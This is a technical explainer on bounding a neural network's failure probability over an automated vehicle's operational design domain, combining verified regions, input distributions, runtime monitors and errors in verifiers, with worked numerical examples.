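# Bounding failure probability over an operational design domain from certified regions and an input distribution

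## Background: local proofs, driving domains and failure probabilities

A bound on failure probability over an operational design domain is an upper limit on how often an automated system will fail in the conditions its makers designed it for. When the system contains a neural network, a formal verifier can prove that the network behaves as specified on every input in some limited region, and data about roads, traffic and weather can indicate how often inputs from that region occur. One can then calculate a bound by adding the probability of an input outside the proved regions to the probability of an error inside them. Driving is the main application, though aviation and robotics have supplied some of the methods.

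A safety argument needs a figure for the whole domain because regulators judge risk over the whole domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, defined unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the domain. The global rules that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 also require manufacturers to build a safety case, a structured argument with its evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Proofs about separate small regions cannot settle such a case until someone calculates how much of the driving falls within those regions.

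### Operational design domains

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic, in which a system's makers intend it to operate. The usual vocabulary comes from ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It groups conditions into scenery elements, which stay in one place, such as roads and traffic lights; environmental conditions, which include weather, light and data connectivity; and dynamic elements, which are traffic and the vehicle itself. The limits have to be objective. For example, if a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should specify a rate, such as below 2.5 mm an hour. Limits can also depend on one another, as when a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h without rain but only 40 km/h when it rains.

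The ISO standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, where the system does all the driving but only under limited conditions. It also distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will operate. These may include weather or traffic outside the ODD, in which case the vehicle needs a fallback such as coming to a safe stop. A failure probability over the ODD does not cover those outside conditions or the fallback.

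A list of permitted conditions also doesn't include how often each one occurs. Light rain is either in the ODD or outside it, whether it falls one day in three or one day in thirty. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, treats a careful description of the input probabilities as a key requirement when engineers define an ODD, but this takes work beyond listing the conditions. An ODD is also written in terms of road types and rainfall, whereas a camera-fed network receives pixels, and a single entry such as "urban road, dry, night" corresponds to an immense number of different images.

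### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network's trained weights and a mathematical description of a region of inputs. It returns an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on that region. If the interval lies inside the permitted range, the result is a certificate, which is a proof that the network's output stays within that range for every input in the region.

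For example, a toy steering network has two inputs, the brightness *a* and *b* of two patches of road on a scale from 0 to 1, and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b). Its output is a steering command, 0.1h₁ − 0.2h₂, as a fraction of full lock. The command must stay within ±0.075 for every *a* between 0.5 and 0.6 and every *b* between 0.2 and 0.3. Over that box, h₁ ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 and h₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. The output therefore cannot fall below 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.01 or rise above 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.05. Both bounds are within ±0.075, so the box is certified.

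Suppose we double the sides of the box, so that *a* runs from 0.45 to 0.65 and *b* from 0.15 to 0.35. The same steps give an interval from −0.04 to 0.08, which exceeds the limit, so there is no certificate. The network is still safe on this box, because its true outputs run only from −0.02 to 0.06. The method lost precision because it paired the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, although no single input produces both. Cutting the box into quarters makes the proof succeed, since the worst quarter has an upper bound of 0.07.

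Practical verifiers lose less than this, but the pattern is the same. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used CROWN, which replaces each hidden unit's kinked response with a straight line above it and another below. The resulting output interval can be wider than the true range but never narrower, and the slack grows with the width of the input set. Splitting the set into smaller pieces helps only when there are few inputs. Halving every side of a box makes four pieces when there are two inputs, but 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ pieces for the smaller images in that study, which have 7,056 inputs (84 by 28 pixels in three colours).

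Ghalan and colleagues avoided the problem by verifying a line instead of a box. In a driving simulator, they rendered the same view in clear air and in fog, then blended the two images using one parameter, *s*, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). Its range is easy to subdivide, and they split it into 16 intervals. They based the steering limit on the room in the lane. A 2.164 m car in a 3.5 m lane has 0.668 m on either side, and at 20 mph a steering error of 0.84 degrees held for 1.85 seconds moves the car sideways by that distance. The verifier then bounded the average steering deviation along the route.

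A test at full fog strength can miss failures at lower strengths, which a proof over the whole range must cover. On an arterial road, full-strength fog caused a network trained only on clear images to deviate by 0.69 of the limit, but at strength 0.41 the deviation reached 1.01 times the limit. In the simulator, that network left its lane in fog on every lap. Other networks earned certificates, but these only bound how far a network's output in fog deviates from its own output in clear air, which may itself be wrong.

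More computing power would not make one certificate cover a driving domain. For image classifiers, the usual region is a norm ball, which contains all images within a small distance of a chosen one, and the certificate requires the classifier to give them all the same label. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) relies on an earlier finding that images of different classes in real datasets lie at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the radius common in robustness studies. A large enough ball therefore includes images whose correct label is different. A ball big enough to reach a night-time version of a daytime image also contains images that no camera can form, as Ghalan and colleagues point out.

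### From inputs to a failure probability

Certificates contain no information about frequency, so the analysis also needs probabilities. A demand is the unit to which a failure probability attaches, such as one image or one encounter with a pedestrian. A failure, F, is the event that the network's output on a demand violates the safety requirement under study. The input distribution, P, gives the probabilities of inputs in operation. For continuous inputs, a density p(x) describes P, and its integral over a region is the probability that an input falls there. Under a density, only regions with volume can have positive probability, so a single image has probability zero, as does a whole line of blended images like the one in the fog example.

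With D for the domain and 1_F(x) for an indicator that equals 1 if the network fails on input x and 0 if it does not, the target quantity is

P(F) = ∫_D 1_F(x) p(x) dx.

Dong and colleagues use this definition for classifiers and call the result the probability of misclassification per random input. Pai gives the version for discrete inputs, with a sum in place of the integral.

A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic: it gets a particular image right every time or wrong every time. The randomness comes from which image it sees next. P(F) is the long-run share of failures when inputs are drawn independently from P, so it depends on both the network and its surroundings. Suppose a network fails on 0.01% of images in clear weather, 0.1% in light rain and 5% in light fog. If those conditions make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of driving, P(F) is about 0.00024. If the same network is used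 on a coast where fog makes up 2% of driving, at the expense of clear weather, P(F) rises about fivefold, to 0.0012.

### Per demand, per hour, and how sure

Regulators and accident statisticians tend to measure risk per hour or per kilometre. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN rules require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, and the European Commission suggested, in a footnote, an indicative 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. P(F) is a probability per demand, so multiplying it by the number of demands in an hour gives the average number of failures per hour.

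The allowed failure probability per demand then depends on what counts as a demand. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. If each frame is a demand and every failure killed someone, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow a failure probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ per frame. If a demand is an encounter with a pedestrian, with twenty encounters an hour, the same target allows 5 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter.

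The frames are also far from independent, because each is almost identical to the one before. At 30 frames a second, a network that fails on one frame in a million produces an average of 0.108 bad frames an hour. If the failures are isolated, one occurs about every nine hours, and the next frame corrects it within a thirtieth of a second. If they come in runs of a hundred, a run occurs about every 926 hours, and the network's output is wrong for more than three seconds. The failure probability per frame is the same in both cases, but only the long runs are likely to cause a death.

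Pai works through a conversion of this kind for an aircraft system that looks for no-entry signs during taxiing. The target for loss or malfunction of the warning, a minor hazard, is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier analysis of how component failures combine allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then assumed two signs per four-hour flight and halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network gets twelve images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them show it. If misses are independent, a network that misses one image in ten will fail to confirm a sign with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the requirement for the network becomes a miss probability of 0.1 per image.

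That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent across images. If glare spoiled all twelve images together, the failure probability per sign would also be 0.1, five hundred times the target. Pai concedes that successive video frames are not independent, but defends the assumption as a way to set a requirement, not to verify that a network meets it. That seems fair, but it makes a measured miss rate of 0.1 per image weak evidence about the failure probability in a taxi operation.

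Confidence, by contrast, describes the assessor's evidence rather than the network. In the same example, Pai calculates that 26,393 independent test images would bring the measured error rate within 0.012 of the true one, except with a probability of at most 0.001. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images needed. The 0.001 bounds the chance that the test sample is misleading, so collecting more data can reduce it without making the aircraft safer. Fifteen minutes of video at 30 frames a second would supply 26,393 frames, but far fewer independent ones. For rare events, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that demonstrating an improvement on one fatal accident per 662 million km at 5% significance would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres.

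### Where the approach came from

The practice of weighting failures by use comes from software engineering. In 1993 John Musa, a reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described it under the name "operational profile", a list of what users do with a program and the probability of each item, which testers could use to focus on what users did most. Reliability engineers still call the input distribution by that name. Partition-based testing added the idea of splitting the inputs into classes, assessing each class, and weighting the results by the profile. Aviation guidance, however, deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software, as Pai notes. It calls for rigour in development instead and keeps numerical targets for hardware.

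The older methods are hard to apply to neural networks. Image inputs have far too many dimensions for ordinary sampling, and a tiny change to an input can change the network's answer, so a correct result at one point is poor evidence about its neighbours. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses these problems by dividing the input space into small cells, estimating how robustly the network gives the correct answer in each, and combining the estimates according to the operational profile. Dong and colleagues extended the method to larger problems and describe it as the first to use both the profile and evidence of robustness.

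However, Dong and colleagues rely mostly on evidence other than proof. They prefer to estimate the proportion of failing inputs in a cell, arguing that a yes-or-no check for extreme cases is neither necessary nor realistically achievable, and that every practical application tolerates some risk. This objection is strong if certificates have to cover the entire domain, but much weaker if they cover only the regions a verifier can handle and the calculation counts everything else as a possible failure.

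## The bound and what each term contributes

Every input in the domain D lies either in the certified set C, the union of all regions that have a certificate, or in the uncovered remainder, U. A failure must happen in one of these two parts, so the probabilities add up exactly:

P(F) = P(F and C) + P(F and U).

The inside error, P(F and C), is the probability that an input lies in a certified region and the network still fails on it, for instance because the proved property is weaker than the safety requirement. Certificates contain no information about P(F and U), but it cannot be larger than the uncovered mass, P(U), which is the probability of meeting an uncovered input at all. Hence the bound:

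P(F) ≤ P(F and C) + P(U).

Replacing P(F and U) with P(U) is the only step that loses information. It counts every uncovered input as a failure, so the bound holds however badly the network behaves in U. The network may nevertheless handle nearly all of these inputs correctly. The toy steering network, for example, was safe throughout the doubled box, but the simple interval method could not prove it, so the box's entire probability would count toward the bound.

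### Four driving conditions

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector has an ODD with four conditions, whose invented frequencies and certified shares are listed below. A condition's certified share is the probability that an input from that condition falls in C. Its uncovered mass is its frequency times one minus its certified share.

| Condition | Frequency | Certified share | Uncovered mass |
|---|---|---|---|
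| Clear day | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.0008 |
| Night | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.0030 |
| Fog | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.0045 |
| Low sun | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.0020 |
| All | 1 | 0.9897 | 0.0103 |

Fog makes up 4.5% of the driving but 44% of the uncovered mass. Low sun has by far the lowest certified share but is so rare that it contributes less than night. Raising the certified share for fog from 0.90 to 0.95 would remove 0.00225 of uncovered mass, slightly more than the 0.002 that certifying low sun completely would remove. On a route where low sun made up 2% of the driving, certifying low sun would be the better choice.

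If the network fails on at most 0.0001 of certified inputs, the inside error is at most 0.0001 × 0.9897, or about 0.0001, and the bound is about 0.0104. Uncovered mass accounts for 0.0103 of that, so better certificates for the regions already covered would hardly change the bound.

The example's failure probability of about one in a hundred is much too high for most uses. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. The example's probability is about a hundred times the threshold for robots.

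Without evidence about uncovered inputs, a target of one in a million requires an uncovered mass below one in a million. The uncovered mass in the example would have to shrink by a factor of about ten thousand. Even if the certificates covered all the other conditions completely, low sun would need a certified share above 0.9998, because 0.005 × 0.0002 = 10⁻⁶. For a car that meets twenty pedestrians an hour, the target allows, on average, less than one uncovered encounter per 50,000 hours.

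### Testing the uncovered inputs

He and colleagues object to methods that treat everything outside a proved region as unsafe, because far fewer situations carry any real risk. They propose to prove safety in one region and use statistics for the rest. In the notation here, that means keeping the outside term in full:

P(F) = P(F and C) + P(F|U) P(U),

where P(F|U) is the share of uncovered inputs on which the network fails. If tests show that this share is at most 2%, the outside term falls from 0.0103 to about 0.0002 and the whole bound to about 0.0003. The inside error now makes up a third of the total, so it has become worth reducing.

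The network needs to pass only 149 independent tests on uncovered inputs, without a failure, to support the 2% limit at 95% confidence. To show a failure probability of 0.0003 without any proofs, it would have to pass nearly 10,000 tests from the whole domain. For a target of one in a million, with no inside error, it would have to pass about 31,000 tests on uncovered inputs, or 3 million from the whole domain without proofs. If the inside error were 0.0001, no number of tests on uncovered inputs would be enough, because that error alone exceeds the target.

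In a supplement, He and colleagues prove that this division reduces sampling error, since *n* tests outside the proved region are equivalent to *n*/P(U) tests on the whole domain. In the example, 10,000 tests would be equivalent to about 970,000. In their proof, the division does not change two other errors that arise when the tests take place in a simulator, where the vehicle and its surroundings may each behave differently from the real ones. The test inputs must also occur in the same proportions as uncovered inputs do in operation, and the resulting bound holds at the confidence level of the tests rather than with certainty.

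Testing only the inputs that the proofs don't cover tightens the bound more than adding proofs to a test of the whole domain. In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) keep a test sample from the whole domain and use the probability of the verified region, which they assume is known, to narrow the margin between the measured error and the true one. With 10,000 tests, 99.9% confidence and a verified probability of 0.9897, their formula reduces the margin from 0.0186 to 0.0132. Even if the verified region covered the whole domain, the margin would shrink only by a factor of √2, and they acknowledge that the formula is not optimal in that case. If all 10,000 tests were on uncovered inputs, the margin of 0.0186 would apply only to P(F|U), and the resulting margin on P(F) would be 0.0186 × 0.0103, or about 0.0002.

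The 2% limit is an average over all uncovered inputs, and it can hide large differences between conditions. To keep them apart, one can divide the domain into non-overlapping cells A₁, A₂ and so on, and add up their contributions:

P(F) = Σ P(Aᵢ) P(F|Aᵢ).

Each cell then gets the limit its own evidence supports, or 1 if there is no evidence. Suppose the engineers have tested uncovered inputs at night and in fog, with a 2% limit for each, but not on clear days or in low sun. The uncovered mass at night and in fog is 0.0075, so it contributes 0.00015 to the bound. The uncovered mass in the other two conditions still contributes its full 0.0028. Adding the inside error gives a bound of about 0.003, ten times higher than if the engineers had tested all four conditions.

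Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar compromise when there are too many cells to evaluate. They suggest evaluating the most probable cells first, stopping once these hold, say, 99% of the probability, and assigning an error of 1 to the rest. This adds at most 0.01 to the result, about as much as the uncovered mass in the example. They also suggest giving the remaining cells the average error of the evaluated ones, but then the result is no longer a bound, because rare conditions may well be harder than common ones, as low sun is here.

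### Overlapping regions and proved failures

Certified regions often overlap, especially when engineers build them around individual test images, so adding their probabilities would count the shared part twice. If one certified region holds 50% of the probability of fog inputs, another holds 45%, and 5% lies in both, together they cover 90%, not the 95% that addition gives. Using 95% would halve the uncovered mass for fog, from 0.0045 to 0.00225, and lower the bound for the whole domain by more than a fifth without justification. Counting part of U twice, by contrast, only makes the bound looser.

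The easiest way to avoid overlap is to cut the input space into boxes that meet only at their faces. If the input distribution has a density, each face has probability zero, so the probabilities of the boxes can be added. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its regions this way. It calls the box probabilities independent, but the sum only requires that the boxes do not overlap.

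Their method also produces a lower limit. If every possible output for a region violates the requirement, the verifier has proved that the network fails throughout that region. With V for the union of all such regions,

P(V) ≤ P(F) ≤ P(F and C) + P(U).

Suppose a verifier finds that the detector fails on regions that make up 2% of low-sun driving. Then P(V) is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, and the failure probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.0104. The detector therefore cannot meet a target of one in a million unless engineers change the network or exclude those inputs from the ODD. The upper bound alone could not have ruled out that target, because the network might almost never fail in U.

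Li and colleagues narrow the interval step by step for Gaussian-distributed inputs. Their program begins with a single undecided region. At each step it takes the undecided region with the highest probability, samples points to estimate where outputs change from safe to unsafe, and cuts the region into boxes roughly along that boundary. CROWN then sorts the boxes into safe, unsafe and undecided. The program stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold.

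This order suits the bound because each step handles the region that contributes most to the gap between the limits. But Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so the program starts from a large box that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. The probability outside the box has to count as uncovered, and at up to 10⁻⁵ it alone could exceed a target of 10⁻⁶.

### Adding a monitor and a fallback

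An uncovered input need not lead to an accident if the car can detect it and switch to a fallback, such as a safe stop. A runtime monitor is a program that checks inputs during operation and flags uncovered ones. The calculation then concerns failure of the whole system, so it must also include the chance that the monitor misses an uncovered input and the chance that the fallback fails.

Let *m* be the probability that the monitor misses an uncovered input, *a* the probability of a false alarm on a certified input, and *b* an upper limit on the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. Then

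P(system failure) ≤ P(F and C) + (m + b) P(U) + a b P(C).

If the monitor misses 5% of uncovered inputs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of certified ones, and the fallback fails 1% of the time, the outside term falls from 0.0103 to about 0.0006. False alarms add only 0.00001, and the whole bound is about 0.0007. Multiplying the probability of a missed input by the 2% failure share from the tests as well would require separate tests on missed inputs, because those may be the ones the network is most likely to get wrong.

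Falling back reduces service. With these figures, the car would fall back on about one demand in 93, or once every four or five hours if it meets twenty pedestrians an hour. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so strict that it rejects every input, which makes the network safe but useless.

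Their own proposal is a monitor that groups records of the network's past behaviour into boxes and accepts a new decision only if it resembles good past behaviour. They bound the error within each box and estimate the probability that a future input will fall within the boxes, but leave combining the two to future work. The inequality above gives a simple way to combine them, which is to weight each box's error limit by the box's probability, sum the results, and add the probability of an input outside all the boxes. Each limit comes from a sample and may be wrong, so the chances of a misleading sample also have to be added up.

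For a controller with few inputs, the monitor can check exactly whether the current input lies in C. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes such a design for robots. Engineers divide the inputs into certified and uncertified regions before deployment, and a runtime shield replaces unsafe actions only in the uncertified regions. If the robot's state estimate is accurate, *m* is zero. But the shield does not check actions in the certified regions, so any inside error remains. The design finds its certified regions with ε-ProVe, a sampling method whose regions may contain a small share of unsafe points. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), an exact count found such points in 2 of 252 regions.

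Camera images rarely allow an exact check, so designers use indirect signs of trouble. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, tested a monitor of this kind on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's network was trained to estimate position and heading from 40,000 images of clear mornings, and it performed badly in rain or snow. The monitor used a second network to compress and reconstruct each image, on the assumption that unfamiliar images would be reconstructed less accurately. It was designed to detect position and heading errors beyond a set tolerance, so *m* here is the probability of missing such an error instead of an uncovered input.

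To set the alarm threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs and noted the monitor's score at the first fault in each run that had one. With *n* recorded faults and a chosen risk δ, the probability of missing a fault on a new run is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), plus a term for any difference between the recorded runs and later operation. In 900 further runs, the measured miss rate stayed below δ + 1/(n + 1) at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with the limit at 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs the fallback interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure.

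These are good results for so few runs, but very low miss rates would require many more. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a thousand takes at least a thousand recorded faults, since with fewer the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time. The overall guarantee also treats every run as if it had a fault. Multiplying the miss rate by the probability of a fault, as the formula above does with P(U), would give a tighter bound.

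Sinha and colleagues deal with fallback failures by planning ahead. A drone that loses its camera and immediately lands could come down on a busy road. Their controller therefore lets the drone continue only while it has a plan for reaching a safe place without the camera, so the drone crosses the road only after the controller finds a plan that ends on the far side. This makes *b* zero if disturbances such as wind stay within known limits and the remaining sensors are accurate. On a real vehicle, the probability that those assumptions fail would replace *b*.

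### When the proofs cover everything

If certificates cover all of D, then P(U) is zero under every input distribution. If the network also makes no errors inside the certified regions, it is right on every input in D, so bounding its failure probability doesn't require an input density.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) achieved this for simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to turn, climb or descend. A precomputed table gives the correct advice for each situation. The real system's table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, much more than current aircraft computers have, so engineers train neural networks to reproduce it in less space. But the networks make mistakes, and a wrong instruction could send one aircraft towards another.

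A safety net corrects those mistakes individually. Christensen and colleagues ran every point of a grid of situations through the networks, about 2.2 million points for horizontal advice and 36.5 million for vertical advice. The networks agreed with the original table on 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical points, and a smaller table stores the correct answer for the rest. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. The complete system takes up 4.76 MiB for horizontal advice and 222.83 MiB for vertical advice.

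The 97.77% is the share of grid points, rather than flights, at which the network alone matches the original table. Without the corrections, converting the other 2.23% into a failure probability would require a density over the inputs, and the result could be tiny or large depending on how often aircraft meet in those situations. With the corrections, the combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, and a less accurate network would only need a larger correction table.

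A computer can check every input only when there are few of them. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) recommends rounding inputs before they reach the network, which limits the number of possible inputs to the deployed program and lets a complete check cover its arithmetic rounding errors too. This works only if the rounded values are accurate enough for the task and few enough to check. The number of possible small camera images with 7,056 values, each with 256 levels, is almost 17,000 digits long. Even for collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues simplified the problem. Their horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards allow speeds of up to 600 knots, about five times as fast.

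Discretisation also limits the guarantee to grid points, because the system rounds each real situation to the nearest one. Horizontal bearings on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction of the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, this shifts the aircraft sideways by about 3,100 feet. The original system interpolates between points instead of rounding.

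Earlier work on a safety net proved agreement over continuous boxes, but only for one time to closest approach and fixed speeds. Christensen and colleagues' guarantee covers only points, and they leave extending it to intervals for future work. Until that is done, advice that is correct for the grid point may be wrong for the aircraft's true position, and calculating how often that happens would again require a density.

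## Errors that remain inside certified regions

The calculation for the pedestrian detector allowed it to fail on one certified input in 10,000, even though a proof covers every certified input. The detector can still fail on a certified input if the proved property is weaker than the safety requirement, the correct answer changes within a region, the car runs slightly different arithmetic from the verified model, or the verifier has a bug.

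### Outputs that are constant but wrong

The usual certificate for a classifier proves only that the label stays the same throughout a norm ball around one image. If the network mislabels the centre, the certificate proves that it mislabels the entire ball. Dong and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that labels every image "dog". A verifier could certify any region for this classifier, however large.

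A safety argument requires astuteness, which means that the classifier is both robust and correct. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) defines a classifier g as robust at x with radius ε if g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ within ε of x, and as astute there if g(x′) = y for every such x′, where y is the true label of x.

Engineers with labelled images can turn robustness into astuteness by removing from C every ball whose centre the network misclassifies. This moves some probability into U but, if the labels are right, leaves no ball in C with a constant wrong output. If wrong labels leave 0.1% of certified inputs in such balls, the inside error is about 0.001, ten times the figure in the example. Regions without a labelled image are harder to handle because someone has to infer a label for them.

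### Regions where the true label changes

A label that is correct at the centre of a certified ball may be wrong elsewhere in the ball. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes at night differs from the background by at most 6 of 255 grey levels. A ball around an image of the empty road with a radius of 8 levels, a common choice, would also contain the image with the pedestrian in it. A certificate of "no pedestrian" for that ball would prove that the detector misses this person.

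A certified region cannot contain inputs from different true classes if the classes are far enough apart relative to the region's size. A distribution is r-separated if inputs with different true classes are always at least 2r apart. A ball around a correctly labelled image then contains only one class if its radius is below 2r. A grid cell needs a radius below r, because two inputs in it can be twice the radius apart.

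Yang and colleagues measured the separation in four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and a subset of ImageNet photographs. For each training image, they found the nearest one with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes (2r) | 2r ÷ radius | r ÷ radius |
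|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the separation as three to seven times the usual radius, which fits the first three datasets. Dong and colleagues apply this range to r, but the measured distance is 2r, so r is only 1.5 to 3.7 times the radius on those datasets. The difference matters for grid cells. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues use a radius of 0.1, and r is 0.106, a margin of only 6%.

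If a distribution is r-separated, meaning that images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image. Changing an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. But this classifier requires knowing every possible image of each class, and the proof doesn't provide a way to train a network that does as well.

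A distance measured on a finite dataset is weak evidence for separation in operation, because the smallest distance in a sample can only shrink as data are added. In SVHN, the smallest distance between classes was zero because one picture appeared twice with different labels, so Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images. That is about 0.004% of the training set, which hardly matters for a benchmark but is about forty times a target failure probability of one in a million. They acknowledge that they cannot determine the underlying distribution, and warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security about tasks such as driving.

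Yang and colleagues also compared test images with training images, and none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images came within 0.22 of a training image with a different label. If images in operation were drawn in the same way as the test set, the probability that a new image falls in a ball of the usual radius around a training image with a different label would be at most about 0.0003, at 95% confidence. This bound is three times the total inside error in the example. When a cell contains data with two different labels, Dong and colleagues assume the network fails throughout the cell, which has the same effect as moving it into U.

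### Differences between the verified and the deployed network

Verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, whereas a car's computer works with limited precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number function, and practically sound if they hold for the outputs that the deployed network actually computes. Rounding can make these outputs differ from the real-number values even for a simple sum. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 instead of 1, though 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer. Parallel hardware may also change the order of operations from one run to the next, so the same image can produce different outputs.

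*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that disproved the results of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues later built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, for instance by swapping the classes. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attack requires the ability to tamper with the network. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually small and matter mainly where the output is already close to a limit.

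Engineers can allow for small differences by requiring a margin. Suppose they round the output weights of the toy steering network to multiples of 1/32, so that 0.1 becomes 0.09375 and 0.2 becomes 0.1875. On the original box, this changes the output by less than 0.011. The certificate still holds because the proved upper bound of 0.05 is 0.025 below the limit. In the worst quarter of the doubled box, the upper bound of 0.07 leaves a margin of only 0.005, and by a simple estimate the output could change by up to 0.0094. The old certificate is not enough there, so the engineers have to verify the rounded network itself, which passes with an upper bound of 0.066.

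Verifying a network with its rounded weights does not account for rounding during each calculation. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound proofs because engineers can bound its rounding error. Preprocessing can also introduce errors. If the car crops or rescales images differently from the verification software, the network receives different inputs, and a label or probability that was correct for a region may no longer be correct.

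### Faults in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program that can produce false proofs, and these are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) tests verifiers on 26 small networks trained to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the usual searches for such mistakes. It keeps the 206 planted errors that even strong searches missed. Any verifier that certifies a region containing one of these errors has produced a false proof.

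Three of the four verifiers they tested did so: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Most of the networks exposed no bug, but α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each block of neighbouring values with its mean. Both relied on a library that assumed the blocks lie side by side and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did not. The developers have since fixed this, but before then an assessor who found that both verifiers agreed would have gained little extra assurance.

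Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 8 of 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect result. The number of incorrect results ranges from 1 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for an early prototype. These counts include both false proofs and cases where a tool claimed a violation without supplying a valid example. They can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

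Some verifiers can output a proof for a separate program to check, so assessors need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Doubt about the whole argument

Wrong labels affect only some certified inputs, so they add a share of failures to the inside error. A fault in the verifier could undermine every certificate for a network at once, and the assessor can only assign a probability to such a fault.

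Suppose an assessor gives probability q to the verifier being unsound, and assumes that the network then fails on every input. If b is the bound when the verifier is sound, the probability that the next demand fails is at most

q + (1 − q)b.

With q = 0.001 and b = 0.000001, the total is about 0.001. The doubt, q, contributes a thousand times as much as the bound, b, and more certificates from the same verifier would not reduce q.

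If the verifier is sound, the failure probability per demand is at most b, which is one in a million in this example. With 99.9% confidence that the verifier is sound, the combined bound is about one in a thousand. Over a million demands, the average number of failures is at most one if the verifier is sound, but could be as high as a million if it isn't. The combined bound describes neither case well, so it is clearer to report b and the 99.9% confidence separately.

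It is also pessimistic to assume that the network fails on every certified input if the verifier is unsound. In two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted errors lay on average within 0.001 of inputs that the network classified correctly. A false certificate may therefore be wrong about only a tiny part of its region. If the network fails on only a share s of certified inputs when the verifier is unsound, this possibility adds about qs to the failure probability instead of q. With q = 0.001, s must be at most 0.001 to keep this contribution to one in a million.

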